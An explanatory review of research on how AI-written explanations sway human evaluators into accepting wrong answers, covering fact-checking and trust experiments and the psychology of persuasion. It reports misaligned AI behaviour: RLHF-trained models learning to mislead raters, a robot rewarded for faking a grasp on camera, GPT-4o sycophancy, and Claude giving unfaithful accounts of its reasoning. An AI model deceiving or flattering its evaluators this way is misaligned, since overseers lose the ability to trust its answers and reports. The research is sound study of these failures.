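# How plausible explanations lead human evaluators to accept wrong AI answers

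## What happens when an explanation leads an evaluator to a wrong verdict?

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, such as a one-line justification, a chain of steps or a full argument with quotations. The person judging the answer reads those reasons too, and researchers have run experiments in fact-checking, medicine and other fields to find out how they affect the decision. A bad argument can help the person notice that an answer is wrong, but it can also make the wrong answer easier to accept.

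In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge claims true or false. One claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees baseball team, had won four World Series championships and 2,326 games, the third-highest win total of any manager in Major League history. The number of wins is right, but it ranks fifth.

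One group of participants saw two short texts about each claim side by side, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote both. The text in favour of the Torre claim ranked him third, which the model had made up, and the text against it ranked him fifth. Both cited evidence from Wikipedia. The invented ranking misled some participants even though they also saw the opposing text.

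Both texts are fluent and cite the same source, and most of the false one is true. A reader who doesn't follow baseball has to choose between "third" and "fifth" with nothing to check them against. These readers at least saw the correction next to the error, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question normally gets only one text, supporting whatever answer the model gave.

### Four possible outcomes

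An evaluator (or judge) is a person who decides whether an AI answer is right. The answer is right or wrong, and the evaluator accepts or rejects it, so four outcomes are possible.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Mistaken rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The correct acceptance rate is the share of right answers that evaluators accept. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate or the misjudgment rate, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Following wrong AI advice is called overreliance. People also reject good advice, and *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, notes that earlier research found both errors to be frequent.

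Researchers need the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers because overall accuracy can hide how often an evaluator accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. An evaluator accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Her verdicts are 80% accurate, even though she accepted 60% of the wrong answers. She would have had the same accuracy if she had accepted every answer without reading it.

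Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, designed their experiment to address this difficulty. They showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because even people who trust everything look like good judges when the model is nearly perfect. Their main measure, "false trust", is the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate. For the evaluator above, false trust is 12 out of 84, or about 14%, while her false acceptance rate is 60%.

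A study that looks only at right answers misses whether explanations help people reject wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with advice from a multimodal AI system, meaning one that works with more than one kind of input, such as images and text. When the advice was right, participants followed it in 69.9% of trials without an explanation and 74.6% with one. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, since their effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between the two kinds of trial.

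Explanations do not always make people more willing to follow wrong advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, the explanations extracted the relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they related to the system's verdict or its certainty. Participants who read them followed wrong advice no more often than participants who had no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that participants said they used the explanations somewhat more often when the system was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). *Show me the evidence* tentatively suggests one possible reason, that an explanation tied closely to the evidence makes inconsistencies easier to notice. The Torre text mentioned Wikipedia but was not tied to the evidence in this way.

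### Why a false acceptance matters twice

A wrong verdict first harms the person who acts on the answer. The harm is almost nothing if the answer is a baseball ranking, but a wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong treatment.

The second harm arises when developers train a model on the evaluator's verdict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will approve of. They then adjust the first model to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method took hold for problems whose goals are hard to specify. In an early demonstration, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to teach programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning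 from Human Preferences*). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing between about 900 pairs of video clips.

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared on video to be grasping it. The evaluators judged what they could see, so the training rewarded the appearance of a grasp. In this case, the researchers fixed the problem simply by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

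In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct outputs, but they can rarely check correctness at scale because doing so typically takes experts with no time limit. Instead, they collect approval ratings from people who are short of time, and they train the model against the reward model's score, which approximates those ratings. Any weakness in the raters' judgment therefore affects what the model learns. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long.

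An explanation makes a wrong verdict worse because the rater's approval rewards the explanation as well as the answer. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues had the model choose an answer and argue for it, and one of their reward models had learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments together. When a rater approves a wrong answer of this kind, the next round of training makes both the answer and the argument that persuaded the rater more likely. Wen and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real evaluators, and found that it did.

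Public ratings appear to have helped push a widely used model in a direction its developer did not want. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes had together weakened its main training signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. The episode is only indirect evidence, because the problem was flattery more than false claims with good arguments. But user approval also failed to reveal the problem before release, when the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

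Developers still train on human preferences. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and adds that Anthropic may train on chats that users report through the thumbs buttons. It is harder to tell how much weight such data gets relative to other signals. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the things its training rewards include whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Where a program can check an answer thoroughly, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer should earn no reward. The second harm is probably greatest where no such check exists and a person's opinion is the only signal.

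### The texts an evaluator may see

From here on, "explanation" means any text that accompanies an answer and gives reasons for it, whether or not the text has anything to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

Many current models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), a document on the model's training and safety, OpenAI describes models that can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Users of the best-known systems seldom see the full trace. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seems to be a summary. For their experiment, the researchers used DeepSeek R1, whose raw traces are available, and had GPT-4o-mini summarize them.

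Other explanations are written after the answer to justify it. Palod and colleagues produced theirs by asking a third model, DeepSeek V3, to defend answers that R1 had given, then showed these explanations to participants. V3 had no part in working out those answers, so its explanations could not be first-hand reports of how R1 reached them.

A one-sided explanation argues only for the answer shown. A two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against it, as the pair of texts about Joe Torre did. Researchers who study how people might supervise very capable AI systems often use more interactive setups. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask questions. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers before the judge. Si and colleagues compare their side-by-side texts to a debate with a single turn. The comparison is fair, but the model wrote neither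 text as a reply to the other, so nobody questioned the source of the claim that Torre ranked third.

In the Torre example, the researchers instructed the model to argue that a false claim was true. This makes "third" an assigned error, meaning a wrong answer that the experimenter told the model or adviser to defend. A natural error is a wrong answer that the model gives when someone simply asks it the question. Assigned errors are convenient because experimenters can produce as many as they need. They may not mislead people to the same degree as natural errors, so readers of these experiments should check which kind the participants saw.

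### Wrong explanations and unfaithful ones

The text that ranked Torre third is factually wrong, which anyone can show with a list of managers. An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes how the model got its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

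In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, while it added 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the result and the other fixing its last digit. When someone asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is correct and gives 95, but the model had not used it, so its explanation was false.

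This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right, because the schoolbook method is easy to follow and correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that also separates whether an explanation describes the model's decision process from whether it contains a sound argument for the answer.

Faithfulness matters more when people use the explanation to judge the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests for it by checking whether people who have read an explanation are better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions than people who have not, as they should be if the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They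 argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge is relying on grounds the program never used.

The two faults can occur together. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic's researchers found no evidence of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and supplied steps that led to the hint. If the hint is wrong, the evaluator gets a wrong answer with a tidy derivation. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the model may have done calculations that the researchers did not find. Tests using other methods also give mixed results. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 was given logic puzzles with planted hints. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of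 the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

A faithful explanation can also be wrong, and that kind may be the most useful to an evaluator. If a model misreads a question and its trace shows the misreading, a careful reader can find the mistake. An unfaithful explanation can hide the same mistake behind steps that look sound. The reader usually cannot tell which kind they are reading, but they do notice whether it is convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing towards the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

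## Why do explanations persuade people regardless of their quality?

Psychologists began studying why weak reasons persuade people decades before language models could write explanations. Their experiments suggest four ways a poor explanation might persuade someone. People may respond to the mere presence of a reason. Working out how a claim could be true may make it seem more likely. Readers may mistake a feeling of understanding for actual understanding, and irrelevant technical detail may impress them. The evidence is stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others, and the best-known experiment is among the weakest.

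### Reasons without content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment at a university library's copying machine. An experimenter approached people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard the request with "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone at the machine is there to make copies.

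Langer and colleagues called this empty reason "placebic", after the placebo pill. It should work no better than no reason if people weigh what they hear, but as well as a real one if they habitually grant favours that come with a reason. The table gives the share of people who let the experimenter go first.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% | 93% | 94% |
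| **Large favour** | 24% | 24% | 42% |

A favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine. For large favours, the empty reason did not make people more likely to agree. Langer and colleagues concluded that people pay attention to the content of a reason once agreeing takes some effort.

The experiment had 120 participants, divided among six groups. In the small-favour groups, 14 of 15 people agreed after an empty reason and 9 of 15 after none, so the famous effect is a difference of five people. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled small and large favours and found compliance of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. The gain from the empty reason is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so chance could easily have produced it. The apparent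 difference between small and large favours is also too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Later studies have not strengthened the case. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) again tested requests at copying machines and found that people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the content. Two further studies by Folkes, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, although their wording differed from that of the 1978 study. Langer and colleagues replied that people are mindful only some of the time. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one popular books repeat.

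The consultancy Irrational Labs summarizes a later trial in which Heino and colleagues (2018) sent teenagers text messages reminding them to wear a motion sensor. Some messages began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Teenagers who received reasons did not wear the sensor for longer than those who received plain reminders.

### Empty explanations from a computer

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to algorithms. They built a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked 30 people with a background in IT to use it to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch.

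Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Afterwards, two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

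Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues described the results without testing them statistically. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised users that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the word "because" did. The salad was also not a wrong answer, since it was a reasonable choice for someone who put weight loss ahead of taste.

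Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with no explanation. Without the empty ones, researchers can't tell whether people responded to what an explanation said or just to the fact that one was given.

Two other experiments suggest that people do notice quality, or at least do not trust every explanation they read. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to a human or did not. Participants who saw the explanations that did not make sense underestimated the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful.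 Fewer people in this group followed the AI than in the group that received no explanation, and participants overall tended to favour their own intuition.

Merely phrasing something as a reason may therefore help persuade people when they have little at stake and no opinion of their own. But these experiments do not establish even that, let alone that any explanation will persuade people.

### Explaining a claim makes it seem more likely

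There is much better evidence that people come to believe what they explain. In an early experiment by Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote why an event, such as a suicide, might have happened later in the patient's life. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they afterwards thought it more likely than people who had not explained it did.

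Imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher. Having students explain the victory as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would reach a major bowl game, but their predictions of its season record did not change.

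Carroll's interpretation was that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and Carter's victory comes to mind easily after people have spent a few minutes picturing it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and gave a different account. To explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While they do this, they look for different information, interpret the evidence in the claim's favour, and overlook other possibilities. Any task that makes people treat a claim as true should therefore raise their confidence in it.

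In a large experiment reported in *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave students information about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. The researchers balanced the evidence by including two risky and two cautious answers from each man. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. A control group solved mathematics problems instead.

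All of them then rated the relationship on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. The control group averaged 8.24, so students seem to have leaned towards thinking that risk-taking helps. Students who had explained a positive relationship averaged 10.12, and those who had explained a negative one averaged 5.87. Explaining a negative relationship thus moved students to the other side of the midpoint, so the effect is distinct from the tendency to favour what one already believes.

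Students who had explained a single relationship were no more confident in their ratings than the control group, so they probably didn't notice that the exercise had swayed them. But they had narrowed their view. When asked to give reasons for their ratings, they mentioned an average of 1.29 possible relationships, compared with 1.55 in the control group.

A second explanation removed the bias. When students explained one relationship and then a different one, their average ratings were between 8.24 and 8.93, whichever two they explained and in whatever order. Explaining why risk-taking might be unrelated to success worked just as well as explaining the opposite of the first relationship, apparently because it reminded students that there were other possibilities.

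Hirt and Markman call the basic effect robust, and other researchers have found it with elections, sporting events and people's predictions of their own performance. It is the best supported of the four mechanisms. But in almost all of this work, participants produced the explanation themselves, whereas people evaluating an AI answer read an explanation written by a model. If Koehler is right, the effect should also occur whenever readers provisionally assume the answer is true to follow the argument. It might not occur if they look for mistakes from the first line.

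An answer may also seem more likely to be correct before any explanation appears. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that merely naming a possible outcome makes people think it more likely, and that imagining or explaining it strengthens the effect. An evaluator who sees only "third" in answer to the question about Joe Torre's ranking is already considering only that ranking.

### Feeling that one understands

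People tend to think they know how everyday things work until they have to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, participants first rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

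Participants rated their understanding of the objects higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts, novices and children.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that in English, "how does it work?" can ask about either. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio carries the sound.

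This result is compatible with the firefighter experiment, in which writing an explanation made people believe a claim more, because the two experiments measured different things. A person who tries to explain a zip discovers how little she knows about zips, but she never doubts that zips work. The students in the firefighter experiment had no expert's account to compare theirs with, and a few plausible reasons were enough to complete the task.

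Reading a model's explanation does not expose gaps in a person's understanding the way having to produce one would. The reader can follow each sentence and still be unable to reconstruct the argument or see where it fails. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers from search engines and AI could deepen this illusion of understanding, particularly if people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

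This is a reasonable inference, but Rozenblit and Keil did not test whether people accept false explanations. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch an explanation are especially likely to overestimate how much they understood. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier research had compared how well people understand correct videos and videos that contain misconceptions.

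A feeling of understanding may do the most harm by stopping people from looking for a better answer. Ptolemy believed that the earth had to be at the center of the universe because otherwise the days would not lengthen and shorten as they do. His explanation was wrong, but it fitted what he saw. An evaluator who feels that everything makes sense has little reason to keep checking, even though a false explanation can produce that feeling as easily as a true one.

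### Irrelevant technical detail

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg et al., 2008) tested whether scientific-sounding detail can hide the flaws in a bad explanation. Participants read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a bad one that did little more than restate the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain regions or brain scans that were irrelevant to the explanation's logic.

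On average, people preferred the good explanations. But both complete beginners and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect was largest for the bad explanations. Neuroscience experts did not find explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience.

The finding has replicated fairly well, though not in every detail. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that superfluous neuroscience raised people's ratings of both good and circular explanations. Adding pictures of brain scans made no further difference. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar preference in other sciences for explanations that included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation.

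These experiments come closest to showing that people can be drawn to a bad explanation as such, because they varied quality and technical detail separately. However, they measured how satisfying participants found the explanations, and they presented the findings themselves as true, so a participant could like a poor explanation without believing anything false. An evaluator has to decide whether the answer is right, and finding an explanation satisfying is only one influence on that decision.

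### Arguments for and against everyday answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how short texts written by a language model change people's judgment of an answer. They took 100 questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, two test sets for language models' common sense. For each question, they used the official right answer and one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom".

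GPT-4o wrote two texts of at most two sentences each for every answer. It had to argue in one that the answer was plausible and in the other that it was implausible, "no matter what". It argued against "bedroom", for example, by writing that many people share theirs. Five people then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the text in favour, five after reading the text against, and five after reading both. This produced 3,000 ratings. For comparison, Palta and colleagues used ratings they had collected in an earlier study, in which people saw the answers alone.

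The text in favour raised the average rating for 28% of the answers in Social IQA and lowered it for 22%. In CommonsenseQA it raised the average for 30% and lowered it for 27%. The text against had a stronger effect, lowering the average for 69% of the answers in Social IQA and 33% in CommonsenseQA, and raising it for only 2% and 9%. When people read both texts, the average fell for 44% of the answers in each collection and rose for 11% in Social IQA and 13% in CommonsenseQA. These percentages count answers, not people who changed their minds. The remaining averages counted as unchanged, presumably after rounding, since five new raters would seldom arrive at exactly the old average.

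The average ratings explain the mixed result. The first row of the table is worked out from the changes that Palta and colleagues report.

| Text shown | Social IQA, right answers | Social IQA, wrong answers | CommonsenseQA, right answers | CommonsenseQA, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| **In favour** | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| **Against** | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
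| **Both** | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Reading an argument for an answer led people to rate wrong answers higher and right answers slightly lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can raise doubts about it. A reader who is told that a piano teacher's "music room" is a plausible place for a piano may wonder why anyone bothered to say so. The 17 language models that rated the same answers did not generally react this way, and their average ratings of right answers rose.

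All three kinds of text narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. In Social IQA, the gap was 1.77 points without a text and about one point or less with any of the texts. That would be a serious loss of judgment, but part of it may come from the study design. The ratings without texts came from an earlier study, and less attentive raters in the later one would also have narrowed the gap. Comparing texts for and against an answer is safer, because Palta and colleagues collected both sets of ratings in the same study. Wrong answers scored roughly a point higher when the text argued for them than when it argued against them.

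### Which mechanisms could explain the result?

A habit of accepting whatever comes with a reason cannot fully explain the shift in ratings, because it would also have raised the ratings of right answers, which had room to rise. But Palta and colleagues did not include empty texts, so their experiment cannot show how much the form of a reason contributed. They found almost no relationship between a text's length and the size of the shift, although none of the texts was longer than two sentences.

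The higher ratings for wrong answers fit the idea that people believe a claim more after thinking about how it could be true. The ratings people gave after reading both texts fit it only partly. In the firefighter experiment, a second explanation returned judgments to the control group's level. Here, wrong answers returned almost to their original ratings, but right answers stayed about 0.7 points below theirs, so the opposing text evidently did more than remind people of an alternative.

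A simpler possibility is that the texts gave people good reasons to change their minds. One question asked what someone covering their arms with a blanket had to do first. The official answer was to get a blanket from the closet. The opposing text pointed out that the person already seemed to have the blanket, which is a fair objection that a careful reader should consider. The answer's average rating fell by 3.2 points. Palta and colleagues note that common-sense answers are seldom simply true or false, so a lower rating for an official answer is not always a mistake.

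The experiment provides little evidence about the other two mechanisms. Palta and colleagues did not report how well people felt they understood the answers. They also did not compare texts with and without irrelevant technical detail, or strong arguments with weak ones. They chose GPT-4o because four people in a preliminary test had picked its texts most often as the best and most believable. The experiment therefore shows that a fluent argument can shift people's judgment even on everyday matters, but it does not show that a bad argument would have shifted it as far.

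## Do people accept false claims more often when a language model explains them?

Palta and colleagues asked people how plausible an answer seemed, but a fact-checker has to decide whether a claim is true. In 2023, Si and colleagues tested whether explanations help with that decision, in the experiment that produced the two texts about Joe Torre. They used GPT-3.5, so the model error rate they found is out of date, but their findings about how people react to those errors may be less dated.

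### Five ways to check a claim

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of statements that crowdworkers based on Wikipedia and wrote to try to fool the people checking them. Si and colleagues chose 200 claims, half of them true, that each took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. They recruited 80 crowdworkers, put 16 in each of five groups, and had each person judge 20 claims. Participants had no time limit, but the instructions discouraged searching the web.

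One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw a short paragraph with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. A fourth saw a two-sided explanation like the pair of texts about Torre, with no overall verdict. The last group saw the retrieved paragraphs together with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation.

ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly with the same ten paragraphs and 59.5% without them. Its wrong verdicts were mistakes it made without being prompted to err.

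Overall, people with no help were right 59% of the time, people with Wikipedia passages 73%, and people with ChatGPT's explanation 74%. Checking a claim took about 1.0 minute with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. Si and colleagues then split the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right and compared all five groups on each set.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
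|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| **Explanation** | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| **Passages and explanation** | 0.87 | 0.43 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted its verdict 65% of the time. People who saw only the claim reached the same wrong verdict 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the wrong ones apparently did not make them stop and think. Participants most often said they had decided as they did because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages (even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong), or because they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

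The evidence for the well-known drop from 0.49 to 0.35 is weak. Each of the 16 participants in the group saw 20 claims, and because the model was wrong 22% of the time, only four or five of the explanations each person saw were wrong. Si and colleagues call the drop significant but do not report a test of it. If the spreads they print beside the averages are standard deviations, as their other tests imply, chance would produce a drop this large about one time in twenty. The evidence for the difference between Wikipedia passages and explanations, 0.54 against 0.35, is somewhat stronger.

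### Two attempts to fix the problem

The two-sided explanation raised readers' accuracy on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong from 0.35 to 0.56 (p = 0.009), but lowered it on the claims ChatGPT had got right from 0.87 to 0.73 (p = 0.008). Readers of a one-sided explanation could adopt its verdict, whereas these readers had to choose between two texts, and the wrong text was sometimes as convincing as the right one. Because ChatGPT was right about most claims, the loss outweighed the gain overall. The two-sided explanation was not clearly better than the Wikipedia passages on either set of claims.

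About 42% of the reasons people gave in this group concerned which text was stronger. One participant felt that the supporting text was "trying too hard" to make the claim true. In another 27% of cases, both texts pointed to the same answer. The researchers had asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to argue each side, but sometimes it could not, or would not, argue for the wrong one. One false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than $100,000. ChatGPT acknowledged in both texts that there was more than one such sled, so participants could reject the claim without choosing between the texts. The experiment was therefore partly a test of how well the model could argue for something false. A model that argued both sides equally well would not have given participants this clue.

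When people saw the passages and the explanation together, their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong was 0.43, higher than with the explanation alone but lower than with the passages alone. The paper's introduction says that both remedies significantly reduced overreliance, but the reduction from this one was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, and most said they had based their judgment on the passages.

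One reason may be that the explanations were more often wrong when the passages were incomplete. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages did not contain all the evidence needed to settle them. ChatGPT judged 68% of those claims correctly, compared with 80% of the others, and people who read the passages also did worse on them. ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages, so when evidence was missing, the passages were a weak check on what it wrote.

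### How some readers noticed the error

Readers rejected wrong explanations about a third of the time, and 40.7% of these rejections were because the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim, deliberately worded oddly, was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A participant observed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Readers can catch this kind of error without knowing anything about Hughes by checking whether the reasons fit the verdict.

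People who also had the passages caught errors differently, relying on the passages in 63.5% of correct rejections and on a self-contradiction in 15.9%. Most of the remaining correct rejections in both groups came from personal knowledge or guesswork.

Personal knowledge was unreliable, however. When readers of the explanation rejected a correct verdict, 46.4% of their reasons were something they thought they knew, or a guess. One participant who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered a music room where well-behaved inmates could play, but ChatGPT had correctly called the claim false. Another 25% of the mistaken rejections came from noticing poor reasoning in the explanation, so finding a flaw does not always lead to a better decision.

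### Separating the explanation from the answer

None of the five groups saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the participants who sided with a wrong verdict might have done so even if ChatGPT had written only "false". An experiment has to compare answers with and without explanations to find out what the explanation adds.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without explanations in an experiment with 308 participants. They registered the design and analysis in advance. Each participant answered eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three clickable sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants did not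 learn during the task which answers were right.

Kim and colleagues deliberately used hard questions. They wrote 32 two-choice questions from two National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. One asked whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, and the correct answer is lungs. To produce a wrong response, they asked GPT-4o why the wrong option was the correct answer. The researchers therefore chose the wrong answers themselves, but they report that the responses resembled what the model wrote when simply asked the question. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

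| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta was right** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Theta was wrong** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. When answers had sources, it raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7. The effects on right and wrong answers did not differ reliably. In the regression, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer that had no sources by about 1.8 (p = 0.002).

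The 4.6-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance on its own. But averaged over responses with and without sources, agreement with wrong answers rose from about 73% to 80%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Agreement with right answers rose from about 70% to 79%. People who saw an explanation therefore agreed with Theta about 80% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. It is a separate question whether explanations made people worse at judging answers or only more willing to agree.

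Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about 7 points in Kim's study, half the 14-point increase in the fact-checking experiment. The comparison group in the fact-checking experiment saw no AI verdict, so the verdict itself may account for some of the larger effect. The studies differ too much to estimate its share by subtracting one figure from the other. Agreement with wrong answers also had little room to rise in Kim's study, because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and a wrong answer without an explanation often matched what a participant already thought. For the same reason, people agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with unexplained right ones.

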